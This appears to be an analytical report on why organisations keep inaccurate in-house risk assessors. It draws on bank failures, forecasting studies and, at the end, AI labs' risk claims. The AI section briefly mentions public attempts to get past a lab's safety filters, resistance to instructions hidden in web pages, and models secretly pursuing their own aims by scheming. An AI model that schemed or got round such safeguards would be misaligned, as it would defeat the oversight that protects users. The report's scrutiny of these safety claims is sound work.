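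For a long time, private forecasters predicted inflation less accurately than the Federal Reserve's staff. *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (Romer and Romer, 2000) found that the staff knew a good deal about future inflation that private forecasters did not. Romer and Romer's 1996 working paper, *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, used staff forecasts from 1965 to 1991 and forecasts from three commercial sources. It tested whether the gap between a staff forecast and a private one predicted the private forecaster's error. Suppose the private forecast was 3% and the staff forecast was 4%. If the staff knew nothing extra, inflation should have been as likely to come in below 3% as above it. Instead, it averaged about 4%, so anyone who had seen both forecasts would have done best to ignore the private one.

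The Fed's staff had some advantages that a private firm could not copy. The Fed devotes enormous resources to forecasting, and its staff may have had a better idea of where its interest rates, which affect inflation, were heading. The result still shows that in-house forecasters whose work stays hidden for years can beat people with a strong financial incentive to be right, but because of these advantages it doesn't show that secrecy is harmless.

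Their lead later disappeared. In *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation*, D'Agostino and Whelan found that between 1992 and 2001 the staff were more accurate only about inflation, and only when forecasting a very short time ahead. In *Fed's forecasting edge ebbed prepandemic, persisted in downside inflation surprises*, Chudik and Martínez García (2026) compared 318 staff forecasts from 1980 to 2019 with Blue Chip, a monthly survey of private forecasters. Over the whole period, the staff's average squared error in forecasting the next year's inflation was 1.63, against 1.58 for Blue Chip. The staff did better in the early years, but Blue Chip was generally ahead from the early 2000s.

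The staff's worst underestimates of inflation were larger than Blue Chip's. In the worst 5% of cases in which inflation came out higher than expected, the staff's forecasts were at least 2.17 percentage points too low, compared with 1.60 for Blue Chip. A central bank that mainly fears runaway inflation would care more about this difference than about the two being nearly tied on average.

Blue Chip is also hard to beat because it combines the forecasts of about 50 firms, which cancels much of their random error. The staff matched it, so they probably beat many of the individual firms. Chudik and Martínez García found that averaging the staff and Blue Chip forecasts reduced the squared error to 1.54, so each contained information the other lacked.

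Throughout these decades the staff worked for the same employer and kept their forecasts secret for years, so working in-house can't explain why they lost their lead. Better public data, a change in how inflation behaves, or the Fed's growing openness about its plans could explain it.

### Budget forecasts

Finance ministries publish their economic forecasts, so anyone can check them. The ministries also have a reason to be optimistic, because a forecast of strong growth lets a government promise tax cuts or new spending without admitting it will have to borrow.

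*Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) examines official forecasts in 33 countries. On average, governments overestimated their budget balance by about 0.2% of national income one year ahead and 1.5% three years ahead, and by more during booms. Euro-area governments, which had promised to keep their deficits below 3% of national income, were even more optimistic than the rest. The limit evidently gave them another reason to forecast small deficits. Chile's official forecasts, by contrast, were not too optimistic on average. Chile had given independent panels of experts the job of estimating the economy's trend growth and the long-run price of copper, its main export.

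Britain made a similar change in 2010, when it moved the official forecast from the Treasury to the new Office for Budget Responsibility, which must assess its own accuracy publicly every year. Ministers no longer control the forecast, but the Office has still made large errors. According to its evaluations, for years after the financial crisis it repeatedly forecast a recovery in productivity growth that did not happen. Ministers may have welcomed those forecasts, but their influence isn't needed to explain them, since many independent economists expected the same recovery. Simply comparing the Treasury's errors with the Office's would also reveal little about the effect of independence, because the years before and after 2010 were so different.

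Publication alone evidently did not stop finance ministries from being too optimistic. Taking the forecast away from people who gain from optimism looks more promising, although Chile is only one example and had unusually disciplined budget rules.

### Banks' risk models

Banks must fund part of their lending and trading with shareholders' money, known as capital, so that losses don't fall on depositors. Capital is expensive, and riskier assets require more of it. Since the 1990s regulators have let many large banks use their own models to estimate some of these risks, so a bank can save money by producing a low estimate.

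#### Counting breaches

Regulators expected this temptation, and they score the models that banks use for trading. In 1996 the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, agreed rules under which a bank states each day a loss that it expects to exceed on only 1% of days. Its supervisor counts the breaches, the days when losses exceeded that figure, over about 250 trading days. An honest and accurate bank should have two or three breaches.

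The bank's capital requirement is roughly its stated loss multiplied by a penalty factor:

| Breaches in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3 |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | 3.4 to 3.85 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 |

Later rules changed the multipliers but kept the zones. The boundaries between the zones reflect the role of luck in testing any forecast of rare events. A bank whose model is exactly right still has about an 11% chance of five or more breaches. If the true breach rate is 2%, twice what the bank claims, the bank has about a 44% chance of staying in the green zone.

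The penalty can cancel the capital saving from under-reporting risk, but only after breaches have accumulated. A bank short of capital today may therefore still find under-reporting worthwhile. Suppose the correct figure is £100 million, which would require £300 million of capital, but the bank reports £80 million. It needs only £240 million while it stays in the green zone. If losses follow a bell curve, the bank can expect about eight breaches a year, which raises the multiplier to 3.75 and the requirement back to £300 million.

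*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found that banks had substantially more breaches in the quarter after their capital fell. The problem was worse at banks with large trading operations and when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when regulators most needed accurate figures. The paper also tested whether the wish to save capital was responsible, using the jump in the penalty after the fourth breach, and the results supported that explanation. Incompetence alone would not explain why the errors depended on how much a bank stood to gain.

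#### Loans

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) examines ordinary lending by German banks after new rules let them use their own estimates of how likely borrowers were to default. The estimates the banks gave regulators were 0.5 to 1 percentage point too low. Loans under the new rules defaulted more often than loans under the older, simpler rules, yet banks had to hold less capital against them.

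The banks also charged higher interest on the model-based loans, which suggests that someone there knew the loans were riskier than the official estimates showed. If so, the banks already had a more accurate assessment and used it to set interest rates, so better training or more talented analysts would not have fixed the figures that went to the regulator.

The bank evidence is the clearest case of bias in a convenient direction, because the errors were larger where low estimates saved banks more. It also suggests that scoring estimates may not remove the bias. Regulators checked the trading models against outcomes and backed the checks with a financial penalty, but the estimates were still too low when banks were short of capital.

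### Markets inside companies, and why agencies ignored theirs

A few companies have let their staff bet on business questions. At Ford, for example, employees predicted weekly vehicle sales. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) studied markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed maker of basic materials. The markets' forecasts were more accurate than those of the companies' own experts, with an average squared error as much as 25% lower.

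The traders in these markets were insiders too, so the improvement can't have come from moving the forecasts outside the company. It could have come from pooling many opinions, rewarding accuracy, or both. Google's market was somewhat too optimistic about the company's prospects, but this bias shrank over time. Experienced traders and those with good records bet against the optimism, and less skilled traders tended to drop out. This resembles the retention effect among stockbrokers, except that weak traders lost only their influence over the price, not their jobs.

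Few businesses have adopted prediction markets, and some that tried them gave them up. The end of the US intelligence market is better documented. The market attracted about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, but one official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited it. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) describes how the National Intelligence Council took charge of the market and then handed it back to the research agency that had helped launch it. That agency's job was to develop new methods, not to run them, and funding ran out in 2020.

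Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew about the government's forecasting projects. Bureaucratic politics came up in 60% of the interviews, decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities in 56%, and ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were in 48%. Only 8% mentioned difficulty of use or lack of transparency as major obstacles. Many of the interviewees had links to forecasting projects, so they may have been quick to blame the bureaucracy. But nearly half thought that colleagues did not know the forecasts were accurate, so even an organisation that measures accuracy may not tell the people who could use the results.

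Companies may have had similar reasons. A prediction market open to staff can show that employees doubt a manager's launch date, which is useful to the company but unpleasant for the manager.

### Working in-house, being scored and having a stake

The table sets these cases beside the stock analysts.

| In-house forecasters | Did anyone score them? | Did the organisation gain from a particular answer? | Result |
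|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts at one investment firm | Not against brokers until late | No obvious gain | Less accurate than brokers' analysts, and too optimistic |
| US intelligence market | Yes | No obvious gain | About as accurate as a public market |
| US intelligence reports | No | Unclear | Less accurate than the market, but disputed |
| Canadian intelligence analysts | Not routinely | Unclear | Well calibrated, slightly too cautious |
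| Federal Reserve staff | By outsiders, years later | Unclear | Ahead of private forecasters at first, later about level |
| Finance ministries | By outsiders | Yes | Too optimistic |
| Banks' trading models | Yes, with penalties | Yes | Risk too low when capital was short |
| Markets at three companies | Yes | Possibly | Better than the companies' experts |

Working in-house does not predict inaccuracy. The Fed's staff and the Canadian analysts are evidence against a general link, and the intelligence market was about as accurate as its public counterpart. The investment firm's analysts seem to be an exception.

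A lack of scoring is a somewhat better explanation, but not a reliable one. The company markets, and perhaps the intelligence market, did better than unscored experts, but they also pooled many people's judgements. The Canadian analysts did well without regular scores, and the banks' trading models did badly even though they were scored regularly.

The best guide to the direction of an organisation's errors is its stake in the answer. Finance ministries overestimated growth and banks underestimated risk, and in both cases the bias grew when the organisation had more to gain. But a stake doesn't explain every error. The investment firm made no obvious profit from overestimating companies' earnings, and Britain's independent forecasters were too optimistic about productivity for years.

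The effect of scoring may also depend on whether the assessor or the organisation has a stake in the answer. A score gives an assessor with no reason to skew the answer useful feedback about random error and habitual caution. But when the organisation can save millions by skewing it, the score has to carry a penalty large and prompt enough to outweigh the saving. The banks' penalty was too small and too slow to do that, at least for a bank that badly needed capital.

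This evidence comes from a biased selection of organisations, because researchers can study only forecasts that somebody wrote down and kept. An employer that insists on clear, numerical forecasts is probably better than average in other ways too. The Canadian division was unusual in putting numbers on its forecasts. In-house assessors who never give numbers may well have a worse record, but nobody can calculate it.

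The cases also differ in too many ways to separate the causes. An agency could separate them by scoring a randomly chosen half of its analysts for several years and comparing their forecasts with the other half's on the same questions. The Good Judgment Project ran randomised experiments on training and teamwork, but its forecasters were mostly volunteers whose employers had nothing to gain from the answers.

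## Why would an organisation keep an assessor who is often wrong?

The investment firm in the 2008 study lost its weak forecasters more slowly than brokers did, which accounted for about a fifth of its analysts' extra error. Researchers have several explanations for why an employer would keep such people, and each suggests a different remedy. For example, scoring forecasts would help a manager who doesn't realise that an assessor is inaccurate, but would do little if the manager already knows and doesn't mind.

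### Nobody can tell

An organisation may keep an inaccurate assessor because it doesn't know how often the assessor is wrong. A credit analyst who judges a ten-year loan to be safe may have changed jobs twice before the borrower defaults. An engineer who puts a dam's chance of failing at one in 10,000 a year will almost certainly retire before any event supports or contradicts the estimate. Even when results arrive quickly, an employer may never look up the old forecasts. Healy's explanation for the inaccurate analysts at investment firms is similarly that performance is harder to measure there.

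If he is right, we should expect employers to keep fewer weak assessors in jobs where results come quickly and often. We should also expect an employer that starts scoring forecasts to begin losing its worst forecasters soon after. The investment firm eventually started comparing its analysts with brokers' analysts, so its later records would be a good test.

### Accuracy is not the job

An assessor who forecasts badly can still be useful. A fund manager deciding whether to sell a share may need someone to explain within the hour why the company has lost its biggest customer. If an analyst does that well, the manager may not care that the analyst's profit forecasts are 10% too high. The investment firm's bonus scheme fits this explanation because it did not directly reward accurate profit forecasts.

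An employer like this would probably keep inaccurate assessors whose colleagues rate them highly, and let go of accurate ones who are slow or unhelpful. Showing managers the forecasting scores would probably make little difference.

This arrangement is harmless as long as nobody relies on the forecasts. It becomes a problem when another department copies the analyst's figure into a model of the firm's potential losses without knowing that the analyst gave the figure little thought.

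### The assessment is a sign of diligence

Managers may also want an assessment for the impression it makes. In their 1981 essay *Information in Organizations as Symbol and Signal*, the organisation theorists Martha Feldman and James March observed that decision-makers often go to great trouble to gather information and then ignore it (summarised on the management blog Eight to Late, 2012).

One argument is that organisations keep an assessor who is often wrong because of how other people judge managers. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a decision was wise, so they judge how the manager made it. After a loss, they will criticise a manager who never commissioned a risk assessment, but seldom one who commissioned too many. A thick report therefore protects the manager even if it is inaccurate or nobody reads it.

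The sociologist Lee Clarke made a related argument about disasters in his 1999 book *Mission Improbable*. He studied plans for tasks nobody knew how to do, such as evacuating cities before a nuclear war or cleaning up an enormous oil spill at sea, and called them "fantasy documents". The planners had almost no experience to draw on, but the plans helped persuade regulators and the public that somebody was in control.

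An organisation that wants assessments mainly for show is likely to spend heavily on what outsiders can see, such as length, credentials and regular updates, and very little on checking old forecasts. It is also likely to accept assessments that arrive too late to affect the decision, and to stop publishing any that begin to make it look reckless.

### Assessors report what the boss believes

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed how an employer can create yes-men without wanting any. The argument has four steps:

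1. A firm wants an analyst to work hard at estimating a risk. It can't observe effort, and the truth will emerge too late to affect the analyst's pay.
2. The boss has a rough estimate too. Hard work brings the analyst closer to the truth and so, on average, closer to the boss. The firm can therefore encourage effort by rewarding agreement with the boss.
3. The analyst has some idea of what the boss thinks, and shifts the report towards it.
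4. The boss can't tell how much of the agreement comes from research and how much from flattery, so the report is less informative.

Suppose an analyst estimates from research that a borrower has a 12% chance of default, and the analyst's bonus falls in proportion to the squared gap between the reported figure and the boss's own estimate. If the analyst doesn't know what the boss thinks, the best guess is that the boss's estimate is also about 12%, so an honest report brings the largest expected bonus. Then a colleague mentions that the boss considers the borrower fairly safe, at 4%. If the analyst thinks this rumour is 50% likely to be true, the best guess of the boss's estimate becomes 8%, and reporting 8% brings the largest expected bonus. The boss sees 8% and can't know that the analyst had estimated 12%.

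Paying analysts a flat salary instead would remove their reason to flatter the boss, but also a reason to work hard. Prendergast found that a flat salary may still be the better choice, and that the flattery problem pushes firms to leave more decisions to the people at the top. Bosses who rate analysts on whether they agree with them will also tend to keep those who share their mistakes.

Yes-men should disappear if analysts have to submit their estimates before they learn the boss's opinion. An employer could easily test this by hiding the boss's opinion from a random half of its analysts.

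Economists have disputed how serious the problem is. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, argue that a better contract can secure both effort and honesty. If so, yes-men survive because employers write poor contracts, not because employers must trade effort against honesty. Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, objects that firms which rely on yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, so the real problem is in government. Competition probably helps when mistakes are frequent and costly, but a bank that underestimates a rare risk can be more profitable than its careful rivals for years before it fails. Block's view also fits poorly with the Canadian intelligence analysts, who worked in government but were well calibrated and erred towards caution.

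### Forecasters find safety in agreement

Assessors may copy each other instead of the boss. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models managers who make decisions in turn and want a good reputation in the job market. Some managers are able and some are not, but nobody knows which, including the managers themselves. The able ones receive real information about an investment and tend to agree because their information reflects the same facts, while the others receive noise.

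Suppose one manager has invested and the next has evidence that the investment is bad. If the second refuses to invest, observers will suspect that at least one of them lacks ability. If both invest and lose money, observers may blame bad luck, since the same surprise could have fooled two able people. The second manager therefore does better to ignore the evidence and copy the first.

In a published comment on the paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that managers in the model copy each other even if able managers are no more likely than others to receive similar information. An early decision can make one answer look likely, and anyone who then contradicts that answer risks looking like a poor judge.

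Employers who compare forecasters with their peers, as brokerages seem to, have no reason to dismiss anyone for a mistake that everybody made. We would therefore expect forecasts to be closer together than the forecasters' private evidence justifies, and forecasters to lose their jobs more often when they are wrong alone than when their peers made the same mistake.

This explanation does not work well for the investment firm. Its analysts could read brokers' forecasts but did not copy them.

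### Everyone would rather not know

Yes-men know that their reports are misleading, but the people described in *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) deceive themselves. The paper assumes that people's feelings today depend on what they expect to happen later. Bad news about their employer is therefore unpleasant long before it harms them, so they are tempted to explain it away or forget it.

Bénabou found that this denial spreads when it harms other people and limits itself when it helps them. Suppose an engineer's savings are all in her employer's shares and her colleagues are ignoring signs that the main product is unsafe. Their denial makes a disaster more likely, which makes the truth more painful for her to face and gives her more reason to look away too. If her colleagues' optimism instead made them work harder and raised the value of her shares, she could face bad news more easily.

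Where people are in denial, they would find an accurate assessor depressing and a reassuring one pleasant. Denial is likely to be strongest among people who cannot easily leave or sell their stake, and they are likely to risk their own money on the false belief. Anonymous forecasts would also help to distinguish denial from flattery, because yes-men would give more pessimistic answers anonymously and people in denial would not.

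### When keeping a weak assessor makes sense

An employer may also have good reasons to keep someone who is often wrong. One is that replacing people is expensive. Suppose a weak credit analyst costs a bank £60,000 a year more in bad loans than a good one, and recruiting and training a replacement costs £100,000. If half of all recruits are weak too, a replacement saves only £30,000 a year on average, and the bank needs over three years to recover its costs. Many analysts will have left by then. Another reason is that a short record mostly reflects luck, so the analyst the bank replaces may only have been unlucky.

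A biased assessor can even be more valuable than an unbiased one. If an analyst always reports exactly half the true risk of default, a bank that knows this can double the figures to get the true risk. The bank can't correct random errors this way, even if the analyst who makes them gives raw estimates that are more accurate.

But the correction works only if the bias is known and stays the same. The banks in the previous section underestimated their trading risks more when they were short of capital, so a fixed correction would have been too small just when the risk mattered most. An analyst who finds out that the bank doubles all their figures may also start halving them to offset the correction.

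An employer with these reasons should be able to give evidence for them. It should know roughly how large the assessor's bias is, and the people who use the forecasts should be adjusting for it. A firm that has never compared forecasts with results can't claim to be correcting for a known bias. These reasons are also much weaker when one error could destroy the firm, because recruiting a better assessor costs very little compared with that loss.

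### Silicon Valley Bank changes an assumption

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups. Its deposits soared in 2020 and 2021, when investors were putting large sums into its customers. The bank invested much of those deposits in long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. In March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion in a day, and the bank failed the next morning.

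The bank used two models to estimate how a change in interest rates would affect it. One estimated the short-term effect on interest income. The other estimated the effect on the "economic value of equity", which is the value today of everything the bank owns minus everything it owes. It picks up long-term losses that next year's income would not show. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review of the failure, the bank had broken its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017.

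The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, another chapter of the review, reports that the bank responded in April 2022 by changing the model to assume that deposits would stay for longer. A consultant's study and in-house analysis supported the change, but the Federal Reserve thought the evidence was poor, partly because many of the deposits were new.

A simplified example shows why the assumption matters. A bank owns $100 of bonds and owes its depositors $90, so its equity is $10. If interest rates rise by one percentage point, the bonds lose 6% of their value, or $6. The bank recovers some of this loss because its depositors still accept the old, low rate, and it recovers more the longer they stay.

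| Assumption about depositors | Loss on bonds | Gain from cheap deposits | Fall in equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| They leave fairly soon | $6.00 | $1.80 | $4.20 (42%) |
| They stay about twice as long | $6.00 | $3.60 | $2.40 (24%) |

If the bank's limit is 30%, the new assumption brings it back within the limit, even though it still owns the same bonds and owes money to the same depositors.

Silicon Valley Bank was soon over the limit again, as interest rates kept rising and customers moved their money. Between March and July 2022, it had also removed its hedges against higher rates because managers were more worried that falling rates would reduce its income.

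The bank then made a similar change to its test of whether it had enough cash to survive a crisis. At the end of August 2022, it was about $18 billion short of what it would need for 30 days. In October it adopted new assumptions that cut the requirement by about $13 billion. The Federal Reserve could not establish why managers made this change, but noted that they made it during severe shortfalls.

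#### Who could have objected?

The bank did no back-testing, the practice of comparing a model's past predictions with what happened. Its income model predicted that higher interest rates would raise the bank's income, but by late 2022 income was falling. That autumn, managers and supervisors both concluded that the model was unreliable.

The bank's financial risk group tended to collaborate with the business instead of challenging it. Internal auditors had been reporting faulty data and poor oversight of the models since December 2020, but lacked the standing to get these problems fixed. The chief risk officer left in April 2022, after the bank and its supervisors concluded that the officer lacked the experience to oversee risk at such a large bank. The post stayed empty until December. So the bank parted with a risk assessor apparently because of criticism from supervisors, not because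 anyone had checked the officer's forecasts.

The board's formal statement of how much risk it would accept included short-term income but not economic value. A board committee received reports of the breaches, but the Federal Reserve found no evidence that the full board knew of them. Senior managers' pay depended on short-term profits and share returns, not on any measure of risk.

Outsiders did not do much better. On 1 March 2023, nine days before the failure, 12 stock analysts rated the bank's shares a "buy", 11 a "hold" and only one a "sell", according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*. Credit-rating agencies also showed little concern. But investors had been increasing their bets against the shares since April 2022, so some people with money at stake had noticed the problem.

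The Federal Reserve (2023) warned that it had written its review with hindsight and in under seven weeks. It was also judging its own supervisors, who had rated Silicon Valley Bank's handling of interest-rate risk as satisfactory. However, a later inquiry by the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (OIG), *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), also found that the bank had ignored early signs of danger and removed its hedges as rates began to rise.

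### Credit Suisse and the Archegos loss

Archegos managed the fortune of the investor Bill Hwang and placed huge bets on a few companies' shares, using money from Credit Suisse and other banks. It gave the banks collateral to cover possible losses. When the shares fell in March 2021, Archegos could not pay, and Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion. A committee of the bank's directors hired a law firm to investigate, and the firm's findings appear in Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021).

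Two teams assessed the risk. One belonged to the business that served Archegos, and the other was an independent credit-risk department. Both used two main measures, and Archegos was far over the limit on each.

The first was an estimate of the most the bank was likely to lose if Archegos defaulted, ignoring the worst 5% of cases. The limit was $20 million, and by August 2020 the estimate was above $500 million. But the bank had changed its method in January, and staff had traced some of the resulting jumps in clients' figures to faulty data. Both teams came to distrust the measure and largely stopped worrying about it.

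They relied more on estimates of what the bank would lose in a market crash, for which the limit was $250 million. In July 2020 the estimate for Archegos reached $828 million, assuming that shares in developed markets fell by 30%. At the end of August the head of the business's risk team asked to use a milder scenario called "Bad Week", in which those shares fell by only 20%. The credit-risk department agreed. Even under that scenario, the estimate was nearly twice the limit. In February 2021 the bank doubled the limit to $500 million, shortly after the credit-risk department had lowered Archegos's credit rating.

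#### The analyst who objected

The head of the business's risk team had spent years in sales and marketing, where Archegos was one of his clients, and had no background in running a risk team. He took the post in 2020 after his predecessor died unexpectedly. The credit-risk analyst responsible for Archegos complained to his supervisor that the team was "run by a salesperson learning the role". The supervisor agreed that the team was not managing the risk properly. The two raised their concerns with the team but accepted an assurance that it was making progress.

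In February 2021 the credit-risk department suggested demanding another $1 billion in collateral. The business replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business", and the bank settled for $500 million. Later that month, software engineers told the head of the business's risk team that the bank's existing rules for Archegos's other holdings would require $3 billion more. The investigators found no evidence that he passed this figure to the credit-risk department. Instead, he asked for less strict rules, under which Archegos would owe about $1.3 billion. Archegos ignored the proposal, and the bank returned $2.4 billion of collateral to it between 11 and 19 March.

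In 2020 the bank had earned $16 million from Archegos, so the loss was equal to more than 340 years of that income.

The bank had also had a warning in March 2020, when it lost $214 million in the collapse of Malachite, a hedge fund that had exceeded similar limits. The same credit-risk analyst had covered both Malachite and Archegos. The bank investigated and set up a committee to watch for dangerous clients. The committee discussed Archegos in September 2020 but set no deadline for reducing the risk, and didn't discuss the fund again for more than five months.

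Credit Suisse imposed serious penalties only after the much larger Archegos loss. According to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Claws Back Pay as It Faults Staff for Archegos*, the bank removed nine executives, punished 23 people in all and recovered about $70 million in pay.

The investigators interviewed more than 80 people, so the report is unusually detailed. But the bank's directors commissioned it, and its main conclusion was that the bank had adequate systems and its staff failed to act on them. That conclusion was more comfortable for the directors than some alternatives.

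### Which explanations fit the two banks?

| Explanation | Silicon Valley Bank | Credit Suisse |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell | Partly. The bank never tested its models, but it could see the breaches. | Poorly. Staff saw the breaches every week. |
| Accuracy is not the job | Well. Managers' pay ignored risk. | Well. The business put keeping the client first. |
| A sign of diligence | Well. The bank often treated risk problems as a matter of compliance. | Partly. A new committee discussed the risk but set no deadline. |
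| Reporting what the boss believes | Possibly. The risk group rarely challenged the business. | Partly. Senior risk staff gave way, but a junior analyst did not. |
| Safety in agreement | Poorly. The bank was unlike its peers. | Poorly. The bank asked for less collateral than its rivals. |
| Everyone would rather not know | Possibly. | Possibly, for those who knew about Archegos. |

Imitation of other organisations is the easiest explanation to reject. About 94% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were above the limit for government insurance, against 41% at other large American banks, and the share of its assets held in securities was more than twice theirs. Copying its peers would have made it safer. Credit Suisse did reduce the collateral it required from Archegos in 2019 after hearing that a rival asked for less. But when Archegos later told it that other banks were demanding more, it didn't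 match them.

Bloomberg Law reported that Silicon Valley Bank had disclosed its economic value of equity for a decade, then dropped it without explanation from the annual report it issued two weeks before it failed. This supports the idea that the bank valued its risk measures partly for appearances, since a bank that used the measure only to make decisions would have had no need to hide an embarrassing figure. But the bank might equally have feared that the figure would frighten depositors, and it could have hidden the measure for that reason even if the measure was accurate and managers took it seriously.

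It is harder to tell whether Silicon Valley Bank's managers were deceiving themselves or other people. Removing the hedges would have been strange if they privately expected interest rates to keep rising, so they may well have believed their own reassuring assumptions. But removing the hedges also let the bank take profits straight away, which raised the managers' pay. The Federal Reserve's review contains no private forecasts by the managers that would settle the question.

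At Credit Suisse, some of the ignorance came from disorganisation. The two co-heads of the business each believed he was not responsible for the American operation that handled Archegos's largest bets. The head of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer could not recall hearing of Archegos until two days before it defaulted. People can't be in denial about a warning that never reached them, and none of the six explanations allows for disorganisation.

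The reasonable grounds for keeping a weak assessor also don't apply to either bank. Neither was waiting for a longer record or adjusting for a known bias, and hiring better people would have cost a tiny fraction of what they lost.

Both banks had a roughly correct warning, and managers replaced it with a milder one. In effect, they chose between assessments as an employer chooses between assessors, and kept the one that let the bank carry on. These banks may not be typical. Investigators examine banks that collapse or lose billions, not those that relax an assumption and come to no harm, and sometimes the new assumption is better.

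Honest corrections should sometimes increase the estimated risk, so looking at several changes together can help to tell them from convenient ones. Silicon Valley Bank adopted a tougher cash test in 2022, but only after supervisors had criticised the old one, and it loosened the new test within months. At Credit Suisse, staff distrusted a new method that raised their risk estimates, with some justification. They then accepted a milder crash scenario because Archegos held shares in large companies that were supposedly easy to sell. By the following January, Archegos itself estimated that selling everything would take two weeks to a month, but the bank kept using the milder scenario until late February.

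## What have AI labs' risk teams predicted, and how has it turned out?

Managers at Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse replaced unwelcome risk estimates with milder ones. Anthropic, by contrast, raised two of its risk ratings in August 2026. AI labs publish a lot about risk, but little of it could ever be checked against what happened.

### Four kinds of claim

Labs forecast what AI will be able to do by a given date, judge whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, claim that their safeguards work, and rate risk in words rather than numbers. The table has an example of each from three labs.

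| Kind of claim | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated forecast | "Powerful AI" will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027 (March 2025) | Models will soon be able to help novices create known biological threats (February 2025) | A new version of Gemini might cross a cybersecurity threshold within a few months (spring 2025) |
| Threshold ruling | Claude Opus 4.6 cannot automate AI research (February 2026) | Astra has reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity (August 2026) | Gemini 3 Pro has crossed no critical threshold (November 2025) |
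| Safeguard claim | Filters and other controls keep models from helping to build biological weapons (February 2026) | ChatGPT agent's safeguards reduce its biological risk enough for release (July 2025) | Gemini 2.5 resists instructions hidden in web pages better than earlier versions did (May 2025) |
| Verbal risk rating | The risk of sabotage is "very low but not negligible" (February 2026) | GPT-4o's overall risk is "medium" (August 2024) | A model that fails certain tests is "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm through scheming (2025) |

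In a policy submission to the White House, Anthropic forecast when powerful AI would arrive, and the period it named has now begun. It defined powerful AI partly as systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The forecast is hard to score even though it is dated, because Anthropic gave no probability and no test for whether such systems had arrived. Two people could look at the same models next spring and disagree about whether the forecast had come true.

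OpenAI's biology forecast deserves some credit. In February 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Five months later, it began treating ChatGPT agent, a model that can operate a computer, as having crossed that threshold. However, OpenAI judged the outcome itself, and it said it was acting as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could give novices that help.

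Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that a revision of Gemini 2.5 Pro might cross its cybersecurity threshold within the next few months. That November it ruled that Gemini 3 Pro had not crossed it. This doesn't count as a failed forecast, because Google DeepMind had only said that the crossing was possible. If it had given the crossing a 60% chance, its Brier score (where lower is better) would have been 0.36, and with a 10% chance it would have been 0.01.

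Outsiders can check a threshold ruling once they can run the model on the tasks the threshold describes. The newsletter *X-Risk Weekly* (X-Risk Daily, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of Astra's development after finding in its own tests that the model had crossed the cybersecurity threshold. A ruling like this is easier to believe than most because it delays the lab's work and costs it money. Rulings that a model has not crossed a threshold let the lab continue development, so they deserve more scrutiny.

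A lab can check its claims about a safeguard within days by paying people to attack it. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to get past a new set of filters in an eight-level demonstration, and four participants got through every level within a week. Such a contest tests how strong a filter is where it is running, but not whether the lab has switched it on everywhere it should.

Ratings expressed in words are the hardest to check. Google DeepMind's researchers wrote that a model that failed their tests was "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims of its own. Only a model that failed the tests and then caused such harm would contradict that claim. OpenAI has since replaced the scale on which it rated GPT-4o "medium".

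### Sixteen opinions about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic relied mainly on its own staff's opinions when it concluded in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. Its automated tests had become too easy. Anthropic reported that the model scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal set. In another set, a score below 0.6 would have shown that the model did not match an entry-level researcher. The model scored 0.613, so the test left open whether it did.

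Anthropic surveyed 16 technical staff, asking whether three months of work on the software and tools around the model would more likely than not make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven chose the most sceptical answer available, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic then messaged the other five and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

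One of the five had never answered the question directly. METR, which reviewed this part of the report, objected that Anthropic had counted this as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

#### METR's objections

A bigger problem is that the lowest answer covers too wide a range. Fifteen people who each put the chance at 1% would have given the same result as fifteen who put it at 45%, so the survey could not distinguish a confident forecast from one close to 50%. If the replacement never appeared, the first group would have a Brier score of 0.0001 and the second about 0.20. The survey alone also could not support a "very low" risk rating. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) recommended offering an answer such as "<1%", or letting people write in any percentage.

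METR also thought the survey's wording might have nudged staff towards low answers. The title included the threshold at stake, and the opening line described their answers as one of the main inputs to the ruling. The crucial question appeared under a label about capabilities "we don't expect to see". Like the analysts in Prendergast's theory of yes-men, the staff could guess which answer would suit their employer. METR considered this a minor issue and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five people it contacted, but METR had seen only summaries of those conversations.

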